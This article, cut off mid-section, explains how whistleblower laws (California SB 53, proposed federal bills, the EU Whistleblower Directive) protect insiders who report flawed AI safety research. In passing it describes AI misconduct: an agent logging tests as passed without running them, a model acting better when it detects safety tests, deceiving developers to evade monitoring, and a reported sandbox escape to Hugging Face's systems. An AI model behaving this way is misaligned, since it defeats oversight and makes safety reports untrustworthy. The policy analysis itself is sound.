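# Whistleblower Protection as a Way to Expose Flawed Internal AI Safety Research

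## Internal safety research and the whistleblower laws that reach it

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Lawmakers have long applied it to industries such as aviation, railways and finance, but it is new for companies that build the most capable AI models. A California statute took effect on 1 January 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered its AI Act since 2 August 2026, and members of the US Congress have proposed several federal laws. Much of what these companies know about the dangers of their models comes from their own research. Few outsiders see that research, so an employee is often the only person who can tell that a published safety claim is based on a flawed test.

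### What the research consists of and what depends on it

Internal safety research consists of the tests, studies and risk assessments that a developer conducts on its own models and safeguards, whether people or AI systems do the work. Many tests measure what a model can do. Testers give it tasks in areas such as virology or computer intrusion and compare its score with a threshold that the company set in advance. In tests of safeguards, people or programs usually try to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse, and testers count how often they succeed. Researchers also study how a model behaves when a task gives it the chance to deceive its operators or disable monitoring. The company uses the results to make a safety claim, which is an internal or published statement that a model or safeguard is safe enough for a given use.

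The company relies on safety claims well before a product reaches customers. During training, results from earlier models and partly trained versions help it decide whether to continue, which dangerous material to leave out of the data, and how tightly to guard the model's weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned). Once the model works, the company must decide whether its staff may use it, perhaps with access to company systems. Staff use can begin months before release, which is the last of these decisions.

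California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53, made part of this practice a legal duty. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, how it responds when a model crosses one, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards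 when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The statute does not require the framework to describe a similar review for decisions to start or continue training.

The public sees little of the underlying work. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Summaries of the risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and are exempt from the state's public records law. An employee who ran the tests can check a summary against the test logs, which an outside reader cannot do. In the act's findings, the California legislature wrote that public trust would benefit from more information at a time when companies research their own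 products' effects, and it listed whistleblower protection among the key instruments of transparency.

AI systems do a growing share of this research. Agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) write test code, run trials, grade answers and draft analyses. The evidence for one model's safety may therefore depend on the reliability of another model, or of the same one. SB 53 addresses this indirectly by requiring the framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

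### Four kinds of flaw

Suppose a developer's framework requires strict safeguards on the sale of any model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. To test a new model, the company has one group of volunteers plan the work with the model's help and another group plan it without. The difference between the groups' scores is below the framework's threshold, so the company releases the model with ordinary safeguards. That decision can be wrong for four different reasons.

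An honest error is a mistake that nobody intended or has noticed. For example, the software that ran the trial might have cut off the model's longer answers, so the volunteers received less help than a paying customer would. The safety claim would then be false even though everyone truthfully reported what they saw.

A company can omit an unwelcome result from a report in which every sentence is accurate. For example, it might run the trial three times, find that the gap exceeds the threshold once, and describe only the other two runs.

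A misreported result is a false statement about a company's research findings or methods. For example, a report might give a lower figure than the one in the logs, or list 200 volunteers for a trial that had 20.

When a company never does the work it promised, there is no data, flawed or otherwise. The framework commits the company to a new trial for every major model, but the schedule slips and the company releases the new model based on its predecessor's score.

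If a manager learns of the truncated answers and publishes the old figure again, the honest error becomes a misreported result. AI agents make these categories harder to apply, because an agent can record a test as passed without having run it. No employee intended that false result, and perhaps none knows about it until somebody reads the logs.

An insider's legal grounds for a report also differ across the four kinds. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban therefore covers deliberately misreported results but not most honest errors. It also covers an omission if it makes the rest of the statement misleading. Skipped work may breach a separate duty, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks or face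 a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### What makes a report a protected disclosure

Whistleblower law mainly bans retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other harm done to a worker because of a report. It does not directly fix any of these flaws. The ban does not require the company to repeat a test, and it does not determine whether the worker or the company is right about the science.

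A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids such punishment. Five things decide whether a report has that protection and what the protection is worth:

- **Person:** whether the law covers this worker, who may be an employee, a contractor or somebody who has already left.
- **Subject:** whether the report concerns something on the law's list, such as a breach of a statute or a danger to the public.
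- **Belief:** how sure the worker must be, and on what grounds.
- **Recipient:** whether the report went to a person or body that the law names.
- **Remedy:** what the worker can obtain if the employer retaliates anyway.

The central provision of SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act lists four such incidents, including a harmful loss of control of a model. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reported shows a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. A report that later proves mistaken can therefore still qualify. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate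 or correct the problem. Remedies include court orders and attorney's fees.

A report must meet all of this provision's requirements to be protected. For example, a covered employee who gives a newspaper excellent evidence of a falsified trial cannot rely on the provision, because it does not list newspapers as recipients.

### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the current bills to the problems the letter raised. The signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements, a grievance that OpenAI's exit agreements had made prominent that year. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover the risks that worried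 them, because those laws protect people who report violations of law and these risks were not yet illegal.

This gap affected internal safety research. In the pathogen example, no American statute in 2024 required the trial, set the threshold or required the company to publish the outcome. An employee who discovered the truncated answers would have known about a serious danger but not about any violation of the law.

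American law offered such a person only partial protection. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the United States has no general federal whistleblower statute. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety only when they come from government employees. Federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most AI safety warnings don't qualify. Most states protect only reports of legal violations; Sayidali and colleagues name one exception, New York.

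They illustrate the gap with an incident from 2026. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The belief that the environment would contain the model was a safety claim about a safeguard. In their view, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who saw the weakness beforehand and warned a government body.

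Legislators can close the gap in two ways. They can make danger reportable even when no one has broken a rule, as the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do by extending the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers. Or they can impose duties on safety research, such as a duty to publish honest summaries, so that insiders can report a failure in the research as a violation. The EU relies on the second method. SB 53 combines the two, though it sets a high threshold for which dangers qualify.

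Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented its protection for people who report lawful but unsafe practices as the first of its kind. The protection was new to AI companies, but the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, found that federal laws for the aviation, automotive and railway industries had for years protected people who reported hazards, including contractors.

### How California arrived at SB 53

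SB 53 grew out of Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model and to keep the ability to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and install safeguards, subject to third-party audit. The bill would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models. According to the Public Press, its whistleblower provisions extended to contractors, advisers and board members.

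Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, quotes his veto message. In the message, Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that SB 1047 lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom then convened an expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The panel recommended that third parties independently assess developers. It also valued insiders for "surfacing misconduct, identifying systemic risks, and fostering accountability" (quoted in the Public Press) and advised protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

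The version of SB 53 that came before the Assembly committee on 16 July 2025 followed much of this advice. It replaced SB 1047's safety requirements with transparency requirements, so developers could choose their methods freely but had to explain them. It protected any employee of a large developer who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. A parallel provision covered outside firms that helped assess or manage such risks, and those firms' staff. Developers would have had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use and the results of assessments by outside contractors, along with any limits they had placed on what those contractors could examine or disclose.

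The committee proposed amending this text to add annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether a company complied with its own safety protocol. Such audits are well suited to catching promised work that was never done, but less so to catching honest errors, because a company can follow its protocol exactly and still run a defective trial.

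The final version of SB 53 dropped the audit requirement, though Illinois has its own audit law. SB 53 still requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties, and to state before each release how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

The Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines in the whistleblower chapter with narrower language. Earlier drafts had covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, but the new text covered only employees with responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. Employees could now report a danger only if it was "specific and substantial" as well as catastrophic. The July text would have made assessments of internal use public, but they became confidential summaries for the Office of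 Emergency Services. The enacted law was broader than the July text in one respect, lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The public record does not show who asked for the narrowing. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters from interested parties but no direct communications with Wiener's office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave as a reason that AI companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that protecting too many people would have raised the number who might abuse the protection. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, answered that the result covered only certain people in certain parts of a company. Gandhi's worry carries some weight for disclosures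 to the public but less for SB 53, which protects reports only to authorities and to people inside the company, and exempts employees' reports to the state from the public records law.

The statute does not support the Public Press's further conclusion that, apart from predictions of mass catastrophe, the law protects a safety warning only after someone has been harmed. Three of the four critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but the statute uses those incidents to define which employees it covers. Those employees may report a danger from a "foreseeable and material risk" before any harm occurs, or a violation of the transparency rules even if it hurt nobody.

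Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The attorney general must publish anonymized, aggregated information about employees' reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027.

### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans, according to the U.S. Congress's record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill, S. 1792, went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House companion, as MeriTalk reported; it became H.R. 3460. The sponsors argue that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter current and former employees from going to the government, according to the Office of Senator Chris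 Coons in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The Right to Warn letter makes a very similar argument.

The bill had support from both parties but did not advance. More than a year later, on 5 June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a page on an unofficial bill tracker, still listed the referral to committee as the latest action.

Grassley and Coons therefore submitted nearly identical protections in June 2026 as amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2027 fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes this bill as setting policy and authorizing funding for most national defense activities. Congress passes such a bill every year, so sponsors of stalled measures often try to attach them to it. The amendment is somewhat broader than Grassley's original bill because, as Sayidali and colleagues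 note, it protects contractors as well as employees.

The defense bill has had an unusually difficult year, for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in mid-July over the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, under a rule that tied it to a disputed voter-identification measure already stalled in the Senate. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a senator moved to take up the Senate bill on 27 July. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed text with one that had come only from the Senate's armed services committee. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should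 Pass a Clean NDAA*, was urging Congress to finish the bill. An amendment submitted in the Senate has no force until the Senate adopts it, both chambers agree on a common text and the president signs the result.

The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is much broader. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would set a federal framework for AI, require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and add its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues still described it as a draft in August.

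### Whether federal law would displace SB 53

Congress can override, or "preempt", state law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a court strikes down one part of the act, the rest remains in force.

Grassley's bill and the defense-bill amendment are unlikely to displace California's protections. Both would create a federal right against retaliation, and such rights ordinarily apply alongside state employment law, so a researcher in California could have both federal and state protection.

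The Great American AI Act, by contrast, would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that states could neither write nor enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" during that period. SB 53's rules on frameworks and transparency reports look like obvious targets. Its whistleblower chapter has a better chance of surviving preemption because it is part of the state Labor Code and governs how employers treat their staff.

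Even then, California's whistleblower protection would be weaker. One of its two grounds for a report is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, which include the ban on misleading statements and the duty to follow the framework. If federal law suspended those rules, an employee who reported a falsified trial would no longer be reporting a violation of California's act and would instead have to show reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger. The draft's own disclosure duties and whistleblower provisions might fill the gap, but how well they did so would depend on their final wording.

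The White House has pressed for preemption by other routes. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatens to cut broadband funding to uncooperative states. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress intervenes. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that in June 2026 the administration proposed that Congress block state AI laws in return for federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification.

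By September, Senate negotiators were debating a stricter federal rule that would require AI companies to show they take reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Such a duty would matter to insiders even without a whistleblower clause, because it would make some careless safety research a breach of federal law.

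### The European rules

The European Union relies on its existing Whistleblower Directive, Directive 2019/1937, rather than a separate whistleblower law for AI. The Directive protects people who report breaches they learned of through their work, in listed areas of EU law. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to put it into effect through national legislation, and several missed the deadline. Each state may give more protection than the Directive requires. An employee in Dublin and one in Paris therefore rely on different statutes with a common minimum.

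The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 87 applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them, but the article took effect, with most of the act, on 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act could rely on the Directive only if the same facts also fell within an area it already listed, such as product safety or data protection.

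The Directive protects reports of breaches, so its value to a safety researcher depends on what the AI Act requires. Providers of the largest general-purpose models, those that pose what the act calls systemic risk, must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces them, gained the power to do so a year later, on the day Article 87 took effect. Some internal safety research is therefore compulsory in the EU, and a provider that skips or falsifies it may be breaking the law. The Directive does not protect reports about a danger that no provision of EU law addresses, however grave the researcher believes it to be.

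| Law or proposal | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 / H.R. 3460) | Introduced; Senate bill in committee | Introduced 15 May 2025; no further Senate action by 5 June 2026 |
| Grassley–Coons amendment to the defense bill | Submitted; defense bill still pending | Submitted June 2026; bill pending on 17 November 2026 |
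| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; would bar state laws on AI model development for three years | Released 4 June 2026; still a draft in August 2026 |
| Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act | In force for reports of AI Act infringements | 2 August 2026 |

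## Who is protected

An insider with strong evidence of a flawed safety test may still lack protection, because each law covers only certain kinds of workers. Under SB 53, protection depends mainly on the person's duties. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it would depend on who pays them, and under the Whistleblower Directive, it depends on whether they learned of the problem through their work.

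### California's two tiers

SB 53 protects only covered employees when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of legal violations in all industries. SB 53's whistleblower provision, reproduced on FindLaw, preserves those employees' right to report violations, including violations of SB 53 itself.

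The difference matters most for honest errors. Suppose an engineer notices that software in the pathogen trial cut off the model's answers. The company published the result in good faith, so it may not have broken any rule. If the engineer is a covered employee and the danger is grave enough, the law protects the engineer for reporting that danger. Any other engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, for example by publishing the old figure again after a manager learned of the fault.

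The reach of "covered employee" depends on what it means to be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of a critical safety incident. The four incidents are:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
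- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, offers a broad and a narrow reading of who the law covers. The broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, because protecting company data helps prevent theft of the model weights. A substantial share of a company's staff could then qualify. The narrow reading includes only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but it considers the question open and expects that courts may have to decide it.

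Developers must inform covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice at least once a year and having them acknowledge it. A company that sends individual notices has to decide who should get one, so receiving one may be an early hint that the company considers an employee covered. An acknowledged notice would be useful evidence of coverage in a later dispute. Employees who never received one could still argue that they meet the definition, but the company would probably contest it.

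The definition also fits poorly with the act's transparency rules. LawAI points out that the new provision protects people responsible for incident risks when they report breaches of those rules, but does not clearly protect people responsible for complying with the rules. A policy specialist who drafts the published risk summaries might therefore have to rely on section 1102.5 instead.

The employer must also qualify as a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Larger training runs have probably added others since. But employees at other companies may not know whether their employer has passed the threshold of 10^26 training operations, and so whether SB 53 applies.

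### Whether protection should depend on the job

The best argument for the limit is that it makes reports more likely to be well informed. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of the risks. The state also has limited capacity to examine technical claims, and LawAI says the attorney general's office still needs access to specialist expertise. Gandhi's worry that the protection could be abused is another reason to keep the group small.

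Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that covering the broadest possible group best protects both whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. California has taken that approach in health care, where the law covers patients as well as workers who report unsafe conditions.

A job description is also a poor guide to what someone knows about a particular test. SB 53 does not limit covered employees to reporting on their own field, so on the broad reading a security engineer who protects the model weights could report a defective pathogen trial after hearing about it from a colleague. The engineer who wrote the trial's software and saw it cut off the answers could not report the defect on the narrow reading. The act already filters out poorly founded reports by requiring reasonable cause, which depends on the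 evidence rather than the person's job.

The limit also forces employees to guess how a court will read the definition before they speak, which will discourage some who would have qualified. A small protected group also makes anonymous reporters easier to identify. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who had used the internal reporting channel, especially if they let only covered employees use it.

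### The federal bill and the European Directive

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects a "covered individual", a term that includes current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. The bill that Grassley introduced in 2025 already names contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues describe their protection as an addition in the 2026 defense-bill amendment. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the House discussion draft, uses the same definition.

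The bill also has no computing or revenue threshold. It would bind anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work, so a researcher at a small start-up would have the same protection as one at OpenAI. The payment requirement leaves a gap, however, because many people who test a company's models are paid by someone else.

The Directive covers a wider group. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for potential whistleblowers that it protects people who gained their information in a professional context. These include employees, the self-employed, subcontractors, suppliers, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, members of management bodies, job applicants and people whose working relationship has ended.

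The Directive also protects some people other than the reporter. A colleague who helps the reporter is protected as a "facilitator", but a support organization is not, because only natural persons qualify. Relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation are protected too. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for relatives. LawAI considers this gap a strong deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in the AI industry. A company that could not lawfully dismiss a covered employee might still pressure the employee's spouse.

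By July 2025, every member state had adopted the national legislation these rights depend on, according to Koivula and Koch, but the European Commission had not confirmed that all of it met the Directive's standards. A 2024 Commission report found that several states needed to improve their protection against retaliation.

### Five hard cases

The table shows how these tests apply to five people who might discover a flaw in a Californian company's safety research. All but the fourth work in California. The Directive column shows what would change if they did the same work in an EU country.

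| Person | SB 53: catastrophic danger | Section 1102.5: violation of law | Federal bill, if enacted | Directive, for the same work in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher outside the risk team | Unsettled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract red-teamer | No, unless a court finds an employment relationship | No, with the same exception | Yes, against whoever pays them | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No | Probably, but only against the evaluator | Only against the evaluator | Probably |
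| Researcher in London or Zurich | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Where they work now: only with an EU employment contract |
| Employee who left last year and reports now | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes | Yes |

**The interpretability researcher.** Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its answers. One of them might find signs that a model recognized the company's safety tests and behaved better during them. Deception of the developer is one of the listed incidents, so on the broad reading the researcher is assessing the risk of a listed incident. The company could reply that it assigned that responsibility to a separate risk team. The researcher would have a stronger case if the company's frontier AI framework relied on interpretability results as evidence of safety. Even if a court chose the narrow reading, section 1102.5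 would protect a report that the company had published a misleading account of the tests.

**Contract red-teamers** are hired to attack a model to see whether its safeguards fail. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for this work, and the Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers them. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might gain protection by arguing in court that they are really an employee. Someone hired for a two-week test would have little chance with that argument.

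Protection also varies by state. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law. A red-teamer in New York might therefore have protection that the same company's red-teamers in San Francisco lack. The federal bill would remove much of this difference, but it would restrict only whoever pays the worker. If a staffing agency pays the red-teamer, the bill would bar the agency from punishing them for a report, but the AI company might still be able to have them removed from the project.

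Employees of outside evaluation organizations would not be covered individuals under the federal bill in relation to the developer whose model they test, because they work for the evaluator. These organizations often test a model before release under an unpaid partnership with its developer. Their researchers may see that the developer published only favorable results, set up a test in a way that predictably understated the model's abilities, or misrepresented the findings to a regulator. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) examines this case in detail.

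The bill would still forbid an evaluator to fire its employees for reporting a developer's violation, since the violation need not be the employer's own. Section 1102.5 probably does the same for an evaluator's employees in California. Neither law would stop the developer from ending the partnership or refusing to work with a particular researcher, and an evaluator that depends on developers for access has reason to fear both responses. The July 2025 text of SB 53 included a provision for outside firms and their staff, but the legislature removed it.

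Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company grants access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence such a person's work under a written contract, whether or not it pays that person. Their precedents include a federal law that since 2013 has protected employees of government contractors, subcontractors and grantees who report wrongdoing, although the government does not employ them. They also cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, as an example of the risk of narrow definitions. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the act, many of them because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress amended the act in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

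In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The case is a weaker precedent for protecting an evaluator's employees than has been suggested, because the workers in it were suing their own employer, while an evaluator's employee would need protection from the employer's partner.

This gap would matter more under the Great American AI Act, which would create a licensed profession of outside auditors. An audit firm could refer violations to the US attorney general, and would have to do so within seven days if a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the firm decided against a referral, an individual auditor could report alone, but would be protected only from retaliation by the firm.

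A researcher hired by a British or Swiss subsidiary will usually fall outside both SB 53 and section 1102.5. According to LawAI, the California Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts are under California law, and such a researcher will usually have a local contract. Someone whose contract names California law has a better argument, but a court would have to decide whether that is enough for a person who works abroad. The federal bill does not mention work outside the United States, and American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise.

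The Directive seldom fills the gap, because neither Britain nor Switzerland is in the EU. Koivula and Koch explain that it covers people based in the EU, even on a non-EU contract, and people based elsewhere who have an EU employment contract. Citizenship is irrelevant. A colleague in Paris is therefore protected, as is a researcher in Zurich whose contract is under German law. People outside these groups may still report to the AI Office. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support group for insiders, gives the example of a California employee in its commentary *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The employee would benefit from the office's confidentiality rules but have no EU protection against retaliation.

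The London researcher can rely on Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which protects workers who report dangers to health and safety or breaches of legal obligations. Switzerland has no comparable statute for private companies, so a Zurich researcher with a Swiss contract is the least protected of the five.

SB 53 clearly applies when a company dismisses a covered employee after they make a report, but it is much less clear whether it applies to someone who leaves first and reports later. The statute refers throughout to a "covered employee" and does not mention former staff, so a court would have to decide whether the term includes them. A company can still harm former staff, for example by withholding equity or suing over a confidentiality agreement. The federal bill explicitly covers former employees and contractors, and it bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment".

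### When an AI agent finds the flaw

An AI agent that runs or grades a safety test may be the first to detect a fault in it, but none of these laws treats the agent as a whistleblower. An agent is not an employee or a contractor, and it has no job or pay for a court to restore. A company that shuts down or retrains an agent after it flags a bad result has not retaliated against anyone in the legal sense.

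Protection begins only when a human reads the agent's finding and passes it on. Suppose an agent that grades the pathogen trial writes in a log that many answers end in mid-sentence. An engineer who reads the entry, checks some of the answers and tells a manager is making their own report, and the usual tests of person, subject, belief and recipient apply to the engineer. Checking matters because agents make mistakes, and a log entry alone may not give the engineer reasonable cause to believe that the trial was defective.

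## Which flaws in safety research can be reported

Bad research is seldom unlawful in itself. Neither American nor EU law sets the number of volunteers a pathogen trial needs or forbids a company from misreading its own data. An engineer who finds the truncated answers can therefore make a protected disclosure only if the fault points to a danger the law recognizes or a breach of a legal duty. SB 53, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Whistleblower Directive define those dangers and duties differently, so the same defective test can be reportable under one law but not another.

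### Danger under SB 53

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk does most of the limiting. Besides the minimum of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the enacted text reproduced by AGORA requires that the model materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. All the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

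- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activities.

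The pathogen trial fits this definition fairly well. It measures help with a biological weapon, and the release of a pathogen would be a single incident. If the comparison group could use textbooks and the internet, a gap between the groups would also suggest that the model supplied more than public information.

Other grave dangers fall outside this provision. LawAI points out that a cyberattack, however large, does not count if a person directs the model to commit it. Hundreds of deaths that occurred through separate channels and at different times probably would not count either. Suppose a faulty test cleared a model to advise patients on drug doses. Its advice might kill more than 50 people over a year, but an employee could not report that danger under the provision because the deaths would not come from one incident or a listed cause.

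The act does not define "specific" or "substantial". Courts may look to the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees and uses the same two words. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court judged how specific a danger was by the likelihood and timing of the harm, and how substantial it was by the severity of the consequences. A researcher who can name the model, the faulty safeguard and the way an attacker would exploit it has a much stronger claim than one who fears that the company's testing is generally poor.

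A defective test rarely meets this standard on its own. The truncated answers show that the company does not know how much help its model gives, but they don't show that the help is dangerous. The engineer would need further evidence, such as a few repeated trials in which the complete answers raised the score above the threshold.

### Violations of SB 53

An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 does not have to show any danger. Reporting a violation is usually the easier way to report a flaw in safety research. Employees outside the risk team can also do this, through section 1102.5.

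Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their own frontier AI frameworks. The ban is not limited to published statements, so it appears to cover the confidential summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. It is less clear whether the ban covers a misleading memo to a company's own board.

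The exemption for good-faith statements covers a company only if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. A manager who sincerely believed a figure but ignored an obvious fault in the data acted in good faith, but not reasonably. The exemption affects what employees can report, because a statement that meets both conditions is not a violation.

The good-faith exemption does not cover a large developer's duty to follow its published framework. If the framework promises a new trial for every major model and the company doesn't run one, it has broken the act even if its executives honestly thought the trial had taken place. Other reportable violations include leaving the results of catastrophic-risk assessments out of a transparency report and failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death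 or serious injury.

How much an employee can report therefore depends partly on how precisely the company wrote its framework. A promise that "two biologists will grade every answer" is easier to break, and easier to check, than a promise of "appropriate expert review." Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned the governor's expert panel that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 reduces this problem by listing the topics that a framework must address and by protecting reports of danger whether or not the company broke a promise, but it does not set a minimum level of detail for frameworks.

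A company can also remove a commitment from its framework. It must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change, and an employee can report a failure to do so. But once the company has properly removed a commitment to human review, a lack of review no longer violates the framework.

### The three grounds in the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as published by the U.S. Congress, would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or either of two kinds of "AI violation".

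One kind of reportable flaw is a violation of any federal law or regulation related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. Few federal laws deal with AI safety research, but some general ones can apply. For example, knowingly giving a federal agency false test results is a crime, and a listed company that misleads investors about a material risk may violate securities law. A breach of state law does not qualify. Gitau and colleagues observe that the federal bill would not protect a researcher who reported a violation of California's framework requirements, and they propose adding state laws on AI to the definition.

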